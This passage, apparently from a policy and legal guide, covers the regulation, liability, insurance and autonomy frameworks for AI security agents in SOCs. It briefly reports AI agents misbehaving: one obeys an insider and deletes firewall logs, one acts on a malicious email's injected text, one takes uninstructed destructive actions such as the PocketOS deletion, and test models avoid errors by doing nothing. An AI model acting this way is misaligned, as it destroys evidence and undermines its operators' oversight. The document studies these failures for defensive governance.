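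The Act exempts some listed systems that have little effect on people, but Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI* notes that a system that profiles individuals doesn't qualify. Splitting the work between several agents probably won't avoid high-risk classification, since Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the draft also covers linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

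### Do the rules on logging and human oversight apply?

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, a condition that technical papers sometimes omit.

*CyberAId* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security platform for financial firms with three levels of human approval. It claims that recording every decision directly implements Article 14 of the EU AI Act. In a related paper on audit logs, Fatouros and colleagues say that Article 14 and the financial-sector law DORA require the log. Neither paper establishes that the platform is high-risk. Article 14 is also the wrong citation for a log, because the logging requirement is in Article 12.

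The platform's "Behavioural Analysis Agent" might well be high-risk, because it compares activity with established patterns to find insider threats, which could amount to monitoring workers. The other agents, which investigate attacks and draft reports, have a much weaker connection to the Act's list of high-risk uses.

A buyer should therefore ask any vendor that advertises compliance with Article 14 why the article applies to its product. If it doesn't, the vendor's oversight controls may still be good, but they are voluntary, and the vendor may face no AI Act penalty for removing them.

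### The postponed dates

The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, so they would not yet apply even to the water company's agent. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems already in use before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains. Public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A private company can't count on keeping the exemption for long, because vendors change their agents often, and a new model or new containment powers could be a significant change.

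The Act already requires every organisation that uses AI at work to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The amendment softened this duty, which previously required a sufficient level of literacy. A SOC could sensibly meet the duty by teaching analysts what kinds of mistakes their agent makes.

### What DORA, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act demand

Three EU cybersecurity laws matter more to most security teams. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. NIS2, a directive that member states write into national law, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It also covers managed security providers. Where DORA and NIS2 overlap, financial firms follow DORA. The Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that make hardware and software for the EU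 market.

| | DORA | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Record all technology incidents; protect logs from tampering and deletion | No general rule on log content; detailed EU rules require managed security providers to keep and protect logs | Products must be able to record relevant internal activity, though users can opt out |
| Outside suppliers | The firm stays fully responsible; contracts for critical functions must include audit rights | Manage security risks from direct suppliers | Check the security of third-party components |
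| Management | The board bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk | The board approves and oversees security measures, and takes training | No specific duty for the board |
| Incident reporting | Major incidents: first notice within four hours of classifying them as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Significant incidents: early warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents: early warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 |

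None of the three laws sets a maximum rate of missed attacks or wrongly isolated machines. They treat an AI agent much like any other technology a company has to manage. A bank could therefore satisfy DORA's rules on contracts and logs while using an agent that often disconnects healthy machines, although the bank's board would be accountable for the resulting risk.

An agent's mistake can be a reportable incident. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, including their availability, so an incident does not require an attacker. If an agent wrongly isolates the servers that run a hospital's appointment system, and the disruption is serious enough, the hospital may have to report it within 24 hours. A company therefore needs to be able to tell quickly when its own agent has caused an outage.

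Agents also make it harder to determine when the reporting period starts. Suppose an agent identifies an attack at 2 a.m. and an analyst reads its report at 9 a.m. The company could argue that it became aware at 9, but a regulator might reply that the company deployed the agent to detect attacks. It is safer to count from 2 and have the agent alert someone immediately. If the agent dismissed the attack instead, the period would probably start when a person discovered the mistake, though the audit trail would still show how long the company had held the evidence.

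Under DORA, a financial firm that uses an agent for a critical function must have contractual rights to inspect the vendor's work. The firm can use this requirement in negotiations to insist on complete records of what the agent isolated and which alerts it dismissed. Other companies may have to bargain for the same access.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires vendors to secure their products, but its duties do not cover the quality of the products' verdicts. The Act clearly covers a flaw that lets attackers take over an agent, but not an agent's misjudgment of a suspicious file. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most other requirements start on 11 December 2027. NIS2 may apply instead if a vendor sells its agent only as an online service.

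Under the July amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This does not cover the AI Act's separate rules on logging and human oversight.

That amendment left DORA and NIS2 unchanged. But the Commission proposed a single portal for incident reports in November 2025 and separate changes to NIS2 in January 2026, so companies should check the current text before building these deadlines into a playbook.

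### Monitoring staff accounts

A security agent reads emails, sign-in records and browsing histories, which are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, so an employer doesn't normally need each employee's consent. The employer still has to tell staff about the monitoring and collect only the data it needs. Because systematic monitoring can pose a high risk to employees, the employer will often have to complete a written impact assessment first. Some countries add their own employment rules or give staff representatives a say in the monitoring.

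The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Locking an employee's account for 20 minutes probably wouldn't qualify. Dismissing that employee because an agent reported them as an insider threat, with no real human review, almost certainly would. A lockout that costs a freelancer several days' pay is harder to classify. A company can reduce the risk by giving people a quick way to reach someone who can restore access.

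These duties also limit the audit trail. The company must be able to justify how long it keeps the agent's evidence, and it needs a contract that controls what the vendor may do with the data, including whether the vendor may train its models on employees' emails.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Six cyber agencies published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). Two are from the US, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the other four are each from a different country. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the Australian edition. The agencies advise governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

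Taken literally, this would rule out most security agents, including those that only give advice. For example, an agent that investigates phishing but can't change anything still has to read employees' emails, which are sensitive.

The rest of the guidance is less restrictive. The agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. They also suggest increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures. A reasonable interpretation is that an agent may do low-risk work alone and more serious work under close human control.

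The agencies want the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Companies should classify each action by how likely it is to cause harm, how large that harm would be and whether someone can reverse it. People should be able to watch the agent, interrupt it and audit it afterwards.

In one of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it complies and destroys evidence. The agencies recommend requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs, and giving agents no write access to logs.

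They warn that a mistake can be hard to trace when one agent plans a task, another gathers information and a third acts, because each may have its own incomplete log. They advise companies to define in their policies who is legally accountable, who owns the risk and who is responsible for errors. For a security agent, this would mean naming an accountable owner for its power to isolate laptops before turning that power on.

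### Can containment be low-risk?

The guidance has no separate rule for agents that act to contain attacks, so a company has to apply the general tests. Isolating one staff laptop can pass these tests if the agent has a strict cap and an analyst can quickly restore the connection. Isolating a server or disabling an administrator's account has a much larger effect and would need prior approval.

Dismissing an alert is harder to classify because an analyst can reopen the case but can't recover data stolen in the meantime. A company that follows the guidance should therefore judge dismissals by the attack they might hide. It could let an agent close ordinary phishing reports but not alerts about administrator accounts.

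Some of the advice suits security agents poorly. The agencies recommend that an uncertain agent stop and ask a person. This is sensible for an agent that approves payments, but a security agent that stops may leave an intruder connected. The advice works only if someone is available to answer, including at night. The agencies also propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but the extra approvals may add little if the models tend to miss the same things.

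Vendors' published advice points towards wider automation, although it was not written in reply to the agencies. Microsoft advises against excluding machines from automatic response, which conflicts with requiring approval for every server isolation. Sophos's Aaron Bugal is closer to the agencies' position, although being able to interrupt an action is a weaker safeguard than having to approve it first.

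The agencies advise companies to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and testing improve. This advice is a good reason to reject autonomy that only saves analysts' time. It is a weaker reason to reject brief, reversible isolation, which can make a company more resilient by stopping an attack from spreading.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST is writing voluntary guidance for organisations adopting AI. The guidance, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Its "Defend" part covers the use of AI in cyber defence, and the other two parts cover protecting AI systems and resisting attackers who use AI.

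The profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST published it on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, and its publication page lists no later draft. NIST describes the discussion at a January workshop as input for the next version. Participants asked for consistent terms, guidance based on specific risks, and practical use cases. A vendor that claims to follow the "Defend" part is therefore citing a text that may change considerably.

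On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for incidents caused by an AI agent. According to the National Law Review, they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy agents can use them too. They are voluntary and expressly not legal or compliance guidance.

The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, because nobody had asked the agent to delete the data. If an agent isolated the wrong laptop while acting within its permissions, or mistook an attack for harmless activity, that would probably not qualify.

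The definition also excludes prompt injection, because the agencies treat an attacker's planted text as an instruction. If an agent isolates the order server because of a malicious email, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident. A SOC that used only this definition would miss most of the failures it should worry about.

Several of the practices are still useful to a SOC, including keeping records of actions that the controls rejected, checking key facts with people and with models from a different family, and pausing similar agents after an incident. Before restarting an agent, the company should replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it, then document the decision and the remaining risk. The agencies also invite voluntary reports of near misses, which could eventually provide evidence that individual vendors don't publish.

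CISA and the NSA helped write the May guidance, which the article overlooks when it claims that this was the first government effort of its kind. The article's prediction that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct is more plausible, though it comes from lawyers who advise companies on such matters. Even when guidance is voluntary, a company that ignored it could have to explain why in a dispute.

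## Who answers for a wrong or missed action, and who pays?

When a security agent makes a costly mistake, the company using it usually bears most of the loss, even if only the vendor can explain what went wrong. Under official guidance, companies should name someone accountable for an agent, but who pays depends largely on the contract, and vendors' standard terms limit the vendor to a small share of the loss.

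### Explaining, controlling and paying

Accountability can mean having to explain a mistake, having the power to prevent the next one, or bearing the loss. With a security agent, these often fall to different parties.

The following two incidents are invented. Both happen at a company with 3,000 computers that pays its security vendor $150,000 a year. In the first, the agent mistakes a backup job for an attack and isolates the order server for four hours, and the company loses $400,000 in profit. In the second, the agent dismisses an alert about a stolen password, and an intruder spends three weeks copying customer files from a cloud service. The company loses $2 million as a result. Half goes to investigators, lawyers and customer notices, and the other half is lost business.

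| Party | What it can explain | What it can change | What it usually loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model, but not what happened in this case | The model | Little, because its contract is with the vendor |
| Security vendor | What the agent searched and concluded | The agent's model, instructions and rules | At most the amount in its contract, plus some reputation |
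| Managed provider | Who was watching the alerts and what they did | Its own reviews and the permissions it manages | At most the amount in its contract |
| Customer | What the server does and why the agent had access to it | Whether to use the agent, and on which machines | The lost orders or the cost of the breach |
| Accountable owner | Why the agent had this authority | The action envelope | Rarely money, but possibly their job |

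After the wrong isolation, the customer can work out much of what happened, since it knows which server went offline and who allowed the agent to act on it. After the missed intrusion, the customer depends on whoever judged the alert. eSentire's *Endpoint Services* (2021), a managed provider's terms, makes the provider responsible for classifying how critical an alert is. But *CNAPP Services* (2026), eSentire's terms for a cloud service, specifies that its SOC does not monitor events until it has finished tuning the system, so a customer that assumed the service had started could have nobody watching.

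Naming an accountable owner isn't enough. A Splunk executive writes in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement* that the chief security officer usually answers to the board and the regulator. In *From Analyst to Agent*, Chourey asks whether the developer, the SOC manager or the risk owner is responsible for an agent's error, but leaves the question open. Ghanem argues that an accountable person needs real authority over the system, and the information, competence and time to exercise it.

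Suppose the vendor changes the model on Tuesday night, and on Wednesday the agent isolates the order server. The security chief signed the containment policy, but had no notice of the change, no error rates for the new model and no way to keep the old one. It is fair to hold the chief responsible for giving an agent access to that server under a contract with those terms, but not for the new model's output. A SOC manager named as the agent's owner is in a similar position if they need another department's consent to switch it off.

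### What standard contracts pay for

A liability cap limits the total that one party can owe the other, often to a year or two of fees. An exclusion of indirect loss bars recovery for certain kinds of loss, commonly lost profits and business interruption. With a cap of one year's fees, the company in the example could recover at most $150,000 for the wrong isolation. If the contract also excludes lost profits, the company would probably recover nothing, because its whole claim is for lost profits.

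Some vendors advertise a breach warranty, but it may not cover the agent's mistakes. CrowdStrike (2021) offered one to customers of its managed service, with a maximum payment of $100,000 for customers with fewer than 5,000 computers and $1 million for those with more than 10,000. It applied only if an outsider gained unauthorised access to a protected machine's operating system and stole, destroyed or irreversibly encrypted data. It therefore did not cover harm done by the product itself, such as isolating the wrong machine or crashing all of a customer's computers with a faulty update.

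The warranty is also narrow for missed attacks. It covers investigation, legal advice, notices to affected people, public relations and ransom payments, but only if CrowdStrike approves the spending in advance. It doesn't cover business interruption or restoring data. It also excludes access to data through a legitimate application with valid credentials, so the intruder with the stolen password would not trigger a payment. CrowdStrike owes the customer nothing if its own insurer refuses a claim.

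The warranty also requires the customer to keep its machines at or above a security setting that CrowdStrike defines. A company that limits its agent, for example by turning off automatic responses to protect its order server, could lose the warranty if that setting requires those responses.

These are the 2021 terms, and CrowdStrike may have changed them. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report CrowdStrike filed in March 2026, confirms that the company still offers a limited breach warranty and has insured itself against the cost. The note also says the company had not incurred any material costs from its warranties and indemnities. This may be because its managed customers suffer few breaches, or because few breaches meet the warranty's conditions.

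SentinelOne's warranty pays only after a ransomware attack on correctly configured Windows machines. An older copy of the warranty limits reimbursement to forensic, legal and recovery costs that SentinelOne approved beforehand.

Contracts often provide service credits, which are discounts for periods when the vendor's service is unavailable. Under Palo Alto Networks' terms, the customer's only remedies for missed availability are those in the service level agreement. Such remedies don't help a customer whose server was wrongly isolated, because the vendor's service was working when it took the server offline.

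An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the customer. CrowdStrike's annual report says its indemnities generally cover claims that its products infringe someone's intellectual property. Such an indemnity would not cover a retailer's lawsuit against the customer over orders that never arrived.

| Contract term | Wrong isolation ($400,000) | Missed intrusion ($2 million) |
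|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees | At most $150,000 | At most $150,000 |
| Exclusion of lost profits | Removes the whole claim | Removes the lost business, but perhaps not the investigation costs |
| CrowdStrike's 2021 breach warranty | Nothing, because there was no intruder | Nothing, because the intruder used a valid password |
| Service credits | Nothing, because the vendor's service was running | Nothing, for the same reason |
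| Intellectual property indemnity | Nothing | Nothing |

To recover even the $150,000, the customer would have to show that the vendor broke a promise. A vendor that never promised a particular error rate can reply that its agent worked as described and that all such agents make some mistakes.

Hiring a managed provider adds another contract but doesn't necessarily increase the compensation a customer can recover. At one service level, BT may automatically quarantine a customer's machines using CrowdStrike's product. The customer signs a list of the machines this applies to, and BT disclaims responsibility for the effect on them. The signed list is a sensible way to limit where BT can act automatically, but it also moves the cost of a wrong quarantine to the customer. The customer can't easily recover that cost from CrowdStrike, whose standard terms exclude liability for what a customer's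 contractors do with its products and make the customer responsible for those contractors.

Under the same terms, CrowdStrike supplies evaluation products without any warranty and disclaims liability for them. This is another good reason to run a trial without giving the agent permission to act.

The customer needs the agent's records to prove its case. Under CrowdStrike's standard terms, CrowdStrike owns the data its products generate, including detections, and the customer may use that data for internal security purposes during its subscription. A customer that discovers a missed intrusion after changing vendors might have to go to court to get the evidence, unless it has negotiated a right to keep the records and use them in a dispute.

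### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

No court has settled who answers or pays for a wrong containment by an AI agent, so the best guide is the litigation over CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. Delta Air Lines (2024) sued the company in a Georgia state court that October. Delta had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and puts its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million.

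Delta's complaint has nine counts, two of which are for legal fees and punitive damages. The others are computer trespass, trespass to personal property, breach of contract, fraud, product liability, gross negligence and deceptive business practices. Delta had not enabled automatic updates, so it argues that CrowdStrike had no permission to install the file. It also argues that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault, and that CrowdStrike did not release it in stages or provide a way to roll it back.

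CrowdStrike's lawyer put its liability to Delta at less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That is at most 2% of what Delta claims. The difference comes mainly from the companies' 2022 contract, which caps damages and excludes indirect losses.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike to proceed, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta had already withdrawn its claims of product liability and deceptive practices. CRN describes the fraud claim as dismissed, but The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says a narrower version survived, about CrowdStrike's promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door". The passages CRN quotes fit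 The Star's account better, because the judge rejected allegations about statements made before the contract and described the fraud claim as more limited than Delta had alleged.

The ruling does not mean that Delta's allegations are true. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* explains that a Georgia court can dismiss a case at this stage only if it is certain that no claim could succeed. The judge also rejected Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, which usually prevents a company from suing for negligence over losses that its contract already deals with. She wrote that both companies were sophisticated and could have agreed to avoid the rule.

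Delta's best way around the contract's liability cap is to prove gross negligence. Georgia defines this as failing to take even slight care, and its courts generally don't let a contract shield a company from liability for it. After the ruling, CrowdStrike's lawyer told CRN he was confident that the remaining claims would either fail or be capped by the contract in the single-digit millions of dollars. Raconteur reports that legal experts thought Delta was unlikely to win, though a victory could have large consequences for software liability.

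When CrowdStrike filed its annual report in March 2026, the case was in discovery, the stage where the two sides exchange evidence. A federal judge has dismissed two other suits over the outage, one by airline passengers in June 2025, because a law deregulating airlines overrode their claims, and one by shareholders in January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* covers both dismissals. The passengers have appealed.

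Delta had to answer for its vendor's mistake. More than 3,000 passenger complaints led the US Department of Transportation to investigate how the airline handled the disruption. The department has since closed the investigation, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

### Would Delta's arguments apply to an agent?

The trespass claim depends on what the customer permitted. A customer that let the agent isolate servers could hardly call a wrong isolation trespass. The claim would be much stronger if the customer had let the agent isolate only laptops and the vendor's update let it isolate servers too. Even then, the customer would have to show that the vendor acted knowingly. The vendor might reply that it knew about the update but not that the agent would isolate this server, and it is unclear whether a court would accept that.

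Delta's argument about testing works less well for an agent's individual mistakes. The faulty update crashed computers so reliably that one test would probably have exposed it. An agent that wrongly isolates one healthy server in 500 could pass hundreds of tests before making that mistake, so a single mistake is weak evidence that the vendor took no care. A vendor that gave every customer a new model on the same day, without checking whether it still caught known attacks, would be closer to CrowdStrike's position.

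In Delta's contract, CrowdStrike promised that its services would be "performed by qualified personnel in a thorough and workmanlike manner". This promise could matter more for agents than it did for the outage, because if an agent closes an alert that no person reviews, the customer could argue that no qualified personnel did the work. Vendors may therefore reword such promises, and buyers should check the new wording.

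The trespass claim doesn't apply to the missed intrusion, because the agent did nothing to the customer's machines. The customer would have to rely on its contract or on a negligence claim, which the economic loss rule could block.

The size of the damages may also depend on the customer's own response. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused their help. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five. A vendor could argue that the company with the isolated order server should have reconnected it in ten minutes instead of four hours. A company that has rehearsed a rollback would lose less money and have a stronger claim for what it did lose.

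### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against software makers, but it does not cover lost orders. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI and software supplied as an online service. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

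Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. The company in the example is not a natural person, and the directive doesn't list lost profit as recoverable damage, so both of the company's incidents fall outside it.

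The directive could apply if an agent cuts off a hospital device and a patient suffers harm, or if it restores an infected laptop to a clean state and erases an employee's family photographs. The vendor's contract with the hospital can't remove its liability to the patient. In its 2021 warranty, CrowdStrike warns customers not to use its managed service on life-support systems. Such a warning might affect whether a court considers the product defective, but it doesn't waive the patient's claim.

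The injured person may also be able to claim from the model developer. Under the directive, software can be a component of another product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A vendor remains responsible for defects it introduces through later updates it controls.

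The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to bring, but withdrew it in 2025. A European company that loses orders therefore still has to rely on its contract and national law.

### Can a security chief be personally liable?

Two American cases have worried security chiefs, but in neither was anyone punished for an honest technical mistake. Joseph Sullivan was Uber's security chief in 2016, when intruders took data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber paid the intruders $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court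 upheld the conviction in 2025.

In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, after Russian intruders used the company's software to reach its customers. The commission accused SolarWinds and Brown of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but allowed a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website. The commission dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

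Sullivan's case was about concealing a breach, and the surviving claim against Brown was about what the company had told the public. A security chief who lets an agent isolate laptops and records the reasons is in a much safer position, even if the decision turns out to be wrong, than one who tells customers that a person reviews every containment when nobody does, or who deletes the audit trail after a missed intrusion. The SolarWinds case ended without a judgment against Brown, but only after two years of litigation. A security chief who agrees to be the accountable owner should therefore ask whether the company's directors and officers insurance covers them and pays their legal costs.

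### What insurance covers in 2026

An insurer may pay some of what the vendor won't, but insurance was expected to cover little of the loss from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of this, as SecurityWeek reported. United Airlines is still in dispute with a cyber insurer that denies owing it anything. The insurer told an Illinois federal court that third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. A payment from a vendor may therefore reduce what a company can claim from its insurer.

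Cyber insurance usually covers the investigation and notification costs of a real breach, so it could pay much of the $1 million spent on those after the missed intrusion. It is less likely to cover losses from the wrong isolation. Many policies pay for lost income only after a waiting period, often eight to 12 hours, and the order server was offline for four. The insurer might also argue that nothing failed, because the isolation tool did what the agent requested. Some policies cover a deliberate shutdown to contain an attack, but they may require that the customer had good reason to suspect one. Coverage depends on the policy's wording, so a company should ask its insurer about this example before giving an agent access to servers.

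Some insurers have started to exclude AI from other kinds of policy. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The exclusions remove cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI, a term the forms define broadly enough to include an agent built on a language model. General liability policies rarely cover lost orders, so the exclusions would matter more to the hospital than to the company in the example.

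The insurer W. R. Berkley has a more relevant exclusion, written for policies that cover professional mistakes or the decisions of directors and officers. It removes coverage for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. A managed provider whose professional policy contains this exclusion may have to pay for an agent's mistake from its own funds, and a small provider might not be able to. A customer that negotiates a higher liability cap should therefore also ask to see the provider's policy.

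Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered policies through the start-up Armilla that cover claims arising when an AI system performs worse than expected. These policies require a baseline measurement of the system's performance, so a vendor that has never measured its agent's error rates may struggle to buy one.

### Should vendors pay more?

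The best reason to make vendors pay more is that they can prevent mistakes that customers can't. A vendor sees its agent's errors across all its customers, chooses the model and can correct a fault for everyone at once, but it currently has only a limited financial reason to do so. CrowdStrike's annual reports show about $178 million in expenses from the outage over two financial years, after insurance. That is about 3% of Parametrix's estimate of the losses at large US companies alone. CrowdStrike's real cost was higher, because that figure excludes lost business and may not include the full value of concessions to customers, but customers clearly bore most of the damage.

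Full liability could bankrupt a vendor. The $5.4 billion exceeds CrowdStrike's revenue of about $4 billion in the financial year of the outage. Insurers can't easily spread this risk, because one bad update can harm thousands of customers on the same day. Vendors would have to raise prices, and smaller ones might leave the market. Customers with good backups and well-chosen limits would then help pay for the losses of those without them.

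Liability would also change how agents behave. A vendor that had to pay for wrong isolations but not for missed attacks could protect itself by making its agent do less. Some models in the OpenSec tests avoided wrong containments partly by taking no action, which let attackers continue. Breach warranties create the opposite incentive because they pay out only for successful attacks, but the amounts are probably too small to matter much. A contract that raises the vendor's liability should therefore cover both kinds of mistake.

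A reasonable compromise is to divide the loss according to who could have prevented it. The vendor would pay, under a much higher cap, if its agent exceeded the customer's limits, if it changed the model without the agreed notice, or if the agent's error rate was well above the rate it had disclosed. The customer would bear the cost of mistakes within the disclosed rate on machines it chose to let the agent act on. The company in the example would then recover much of its $400,000 loss if it had permitted the agent to isolate only laptops, but nothing if it had chosen to include the order server.

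## How can the evidence be combined into a decision to widen autonomy?

A company that uses a security agent usually bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes, so it needs a sound way to decide what the agent may do alone. It can consider one action at a time, write down what would have to be true for the agent to act without approval, test those claims in stages, and set conditions for withdrawing the permission. Several frameworks from 2026 cover parts of this process, but none comes with evidence that companies make better decisions by using it.

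A hypothetical company has 3,000 computers, including 2,400 staff laptops. Its agent proposes isolating a laptop about 20 times a month, and an analyst approves or rejects each proposal. The company now wants the agent to isolate up to five laptops an hour without approval, which would move this action from approved to bounded autonomy.

### Permission for an action, not a product

The company has to decide how much autonomy to allow for each action separately, because an agent's actions differ in how often they go wrong and how much harm a mistake does. A good record with laptops is weak evidence about servers, where backups and migrations can look like attacks.

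The Security Autonomy Matrix, a template for security leaders, sets a separate autonomy level for each of five kinds of action: reading data, making changes the agent can reverse, sending messages outside the team, spending money, and deleting. Isolating a laptop counts as a reversible change because the agent can reconnect it. Quarantining a file counts as deleting because the file can be restored only from a saved copy. Stopping a program also counts as deleting because it destroys the contents of the program's memory, which may include the only evidence of an attack.

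These classes are still too broad for a SOC. Dismissing an alert falls into the same class as isolating a laptop because the agent can undo both, but a wrong dismissal can let an intruder copy data for weeks. The company should decide about dismissals separately, and in this example the agent has no permission to dismiss alerts.

The right decision can also depend on timing. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, borrow the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, meaning the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Their version for security agents is a set of permitted combinations:

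permission ⊆ assets × times × data × responses

A company might grant an agent autonomy for a specific combination of action, machine, data and conditions, such as isolating a test machine that holds no sensitive data while operations are normal. In one scenario from Kang and colleagues, an agent sees a program renaming many files on an important server, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of a bulk migration that the company had approved, but the agent's limits did not account for it. Kang and colleagues would reduce the agent to advisory autonomy whenever it lacks current information about planned changes, and would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment.

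The scenario also shows how easily reviewers can misclassify an action. The agent freezes a service account as well, and Kang and colleagues treat the whole response as reversible. Elsewhere, however, they use freezing a service account on a critical system as their example of a high-impact action.

### Ghanem's five criteria

Ghanem proposes a rule for the highest autonomy level an action may have, based on five properties. They are how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone can undo it, whether the decision can wait for a person, whether something independent of the agent can check it, and whether attackers can influence the evidence. He considers reversibility the most important. This is a simplified version of his rule:

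| Highest level | Conditions | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Automatic and fast to undo, little harm, strong independent check, little exposure to attackers | Adding context to alerts and removing duplicates |
| Bounded | Easy to undo or to check, and too urgent for human review; or only one condition for independence is missing | Blocking an address, with automatic expiry |
| Approved | Serious harm or hard to undo, and enough time for review | Isolating a production system that has no automatic restoration |
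| Advisory | Hard to check independently, and either serious harm or high exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system |

People must always decide whether to change the agent's limits, accept the remaining risk or replace its model.

Laptop isolation fits two rows of this table. It is easy to undo and often urgent, which allows bounded autonomy. But attackers write some of the evidence, and the company may have no independent way to check that a laptop is infected, which limits the system to advice. Ghanem seems to give priority to reversibility, since he permits bounded isolation of a production machine if the company has tested automatic restoration.

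The company can avoid the conflict by adding the missing check. The agent could isolate a laptop on its own only if a fixed detection rule has also fired, based on evidence the suspect program could not have written. Other cases would still go to an analyst.

Urgency depends partly on staffing. An analyst who is free and needs ten minutes can usually respond before the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data reaches a second machine. At 3 a.m., with nobody on shift, the same decision might wait hours. The case for bounded autonomy is stronger at night, but that is also when a wrongly isolated employee would have the most trouble finding help.

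Ghanem writes that alert triage already meets the conditions for higher autonomy. That is reasonable for adding context to alerts, but not for dismissing them. Attackers can influence the evidence and a wrong dismissal can do serious harm, so his own rule would allow the system only to give advice unless there is a strong independent check. He leaves the accountable owner to define "high" and "low", so two companies could follow the rule and reach different answers.

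### A named person and an expiry date

The Security Autonomy Matrix includes administrative details that Ghanem's rule lacks. Each row covers one workflow and records the autonomy levels, the person accountable for the agent, the point at which someone can approve or reverse an action, the remaining risk, and the events that would reopen the decision. Each row also has an expiry date. If nobody renews the row by then, the agent again needs approval for everything it used to do alone.

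One sample row in the matrix covers isolation, which an analyst approves case by case at first. If isolations are accurate for a full quarter, that justifies letting the agent act alone on high-confidence detections, for up to five workstations per incident. Two false isolations in a quarter justify returning to analyst approval.

"A quarter of accurate isolations" is a weak standard because it doesn't specify how many isolations the system must make, and there could be three or 300 in those three months. Twelve correct isolations in a row would still be consistent with an error rate of about 22%.

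Zheng and colleagues' ExxonMobil framework scores capability and permission separately. They describe two systems in use at the company, both with one level less autonomy than their capability would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work towards a goal without supervision, but a person oversees it because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, and it may only advise.

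Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error rates or comparison with systems approved another way, and they leave evaluation to future work. The other proposals have no better support. Ghanem reports no experiment, the matrix's sample rows use invented values, and Kang and colleagues applied their scheme to two imagined failures. A useful test would have several teams independently classify the same actions, to see whether they agree, then track what went wrong over the following year.

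### The assurance case

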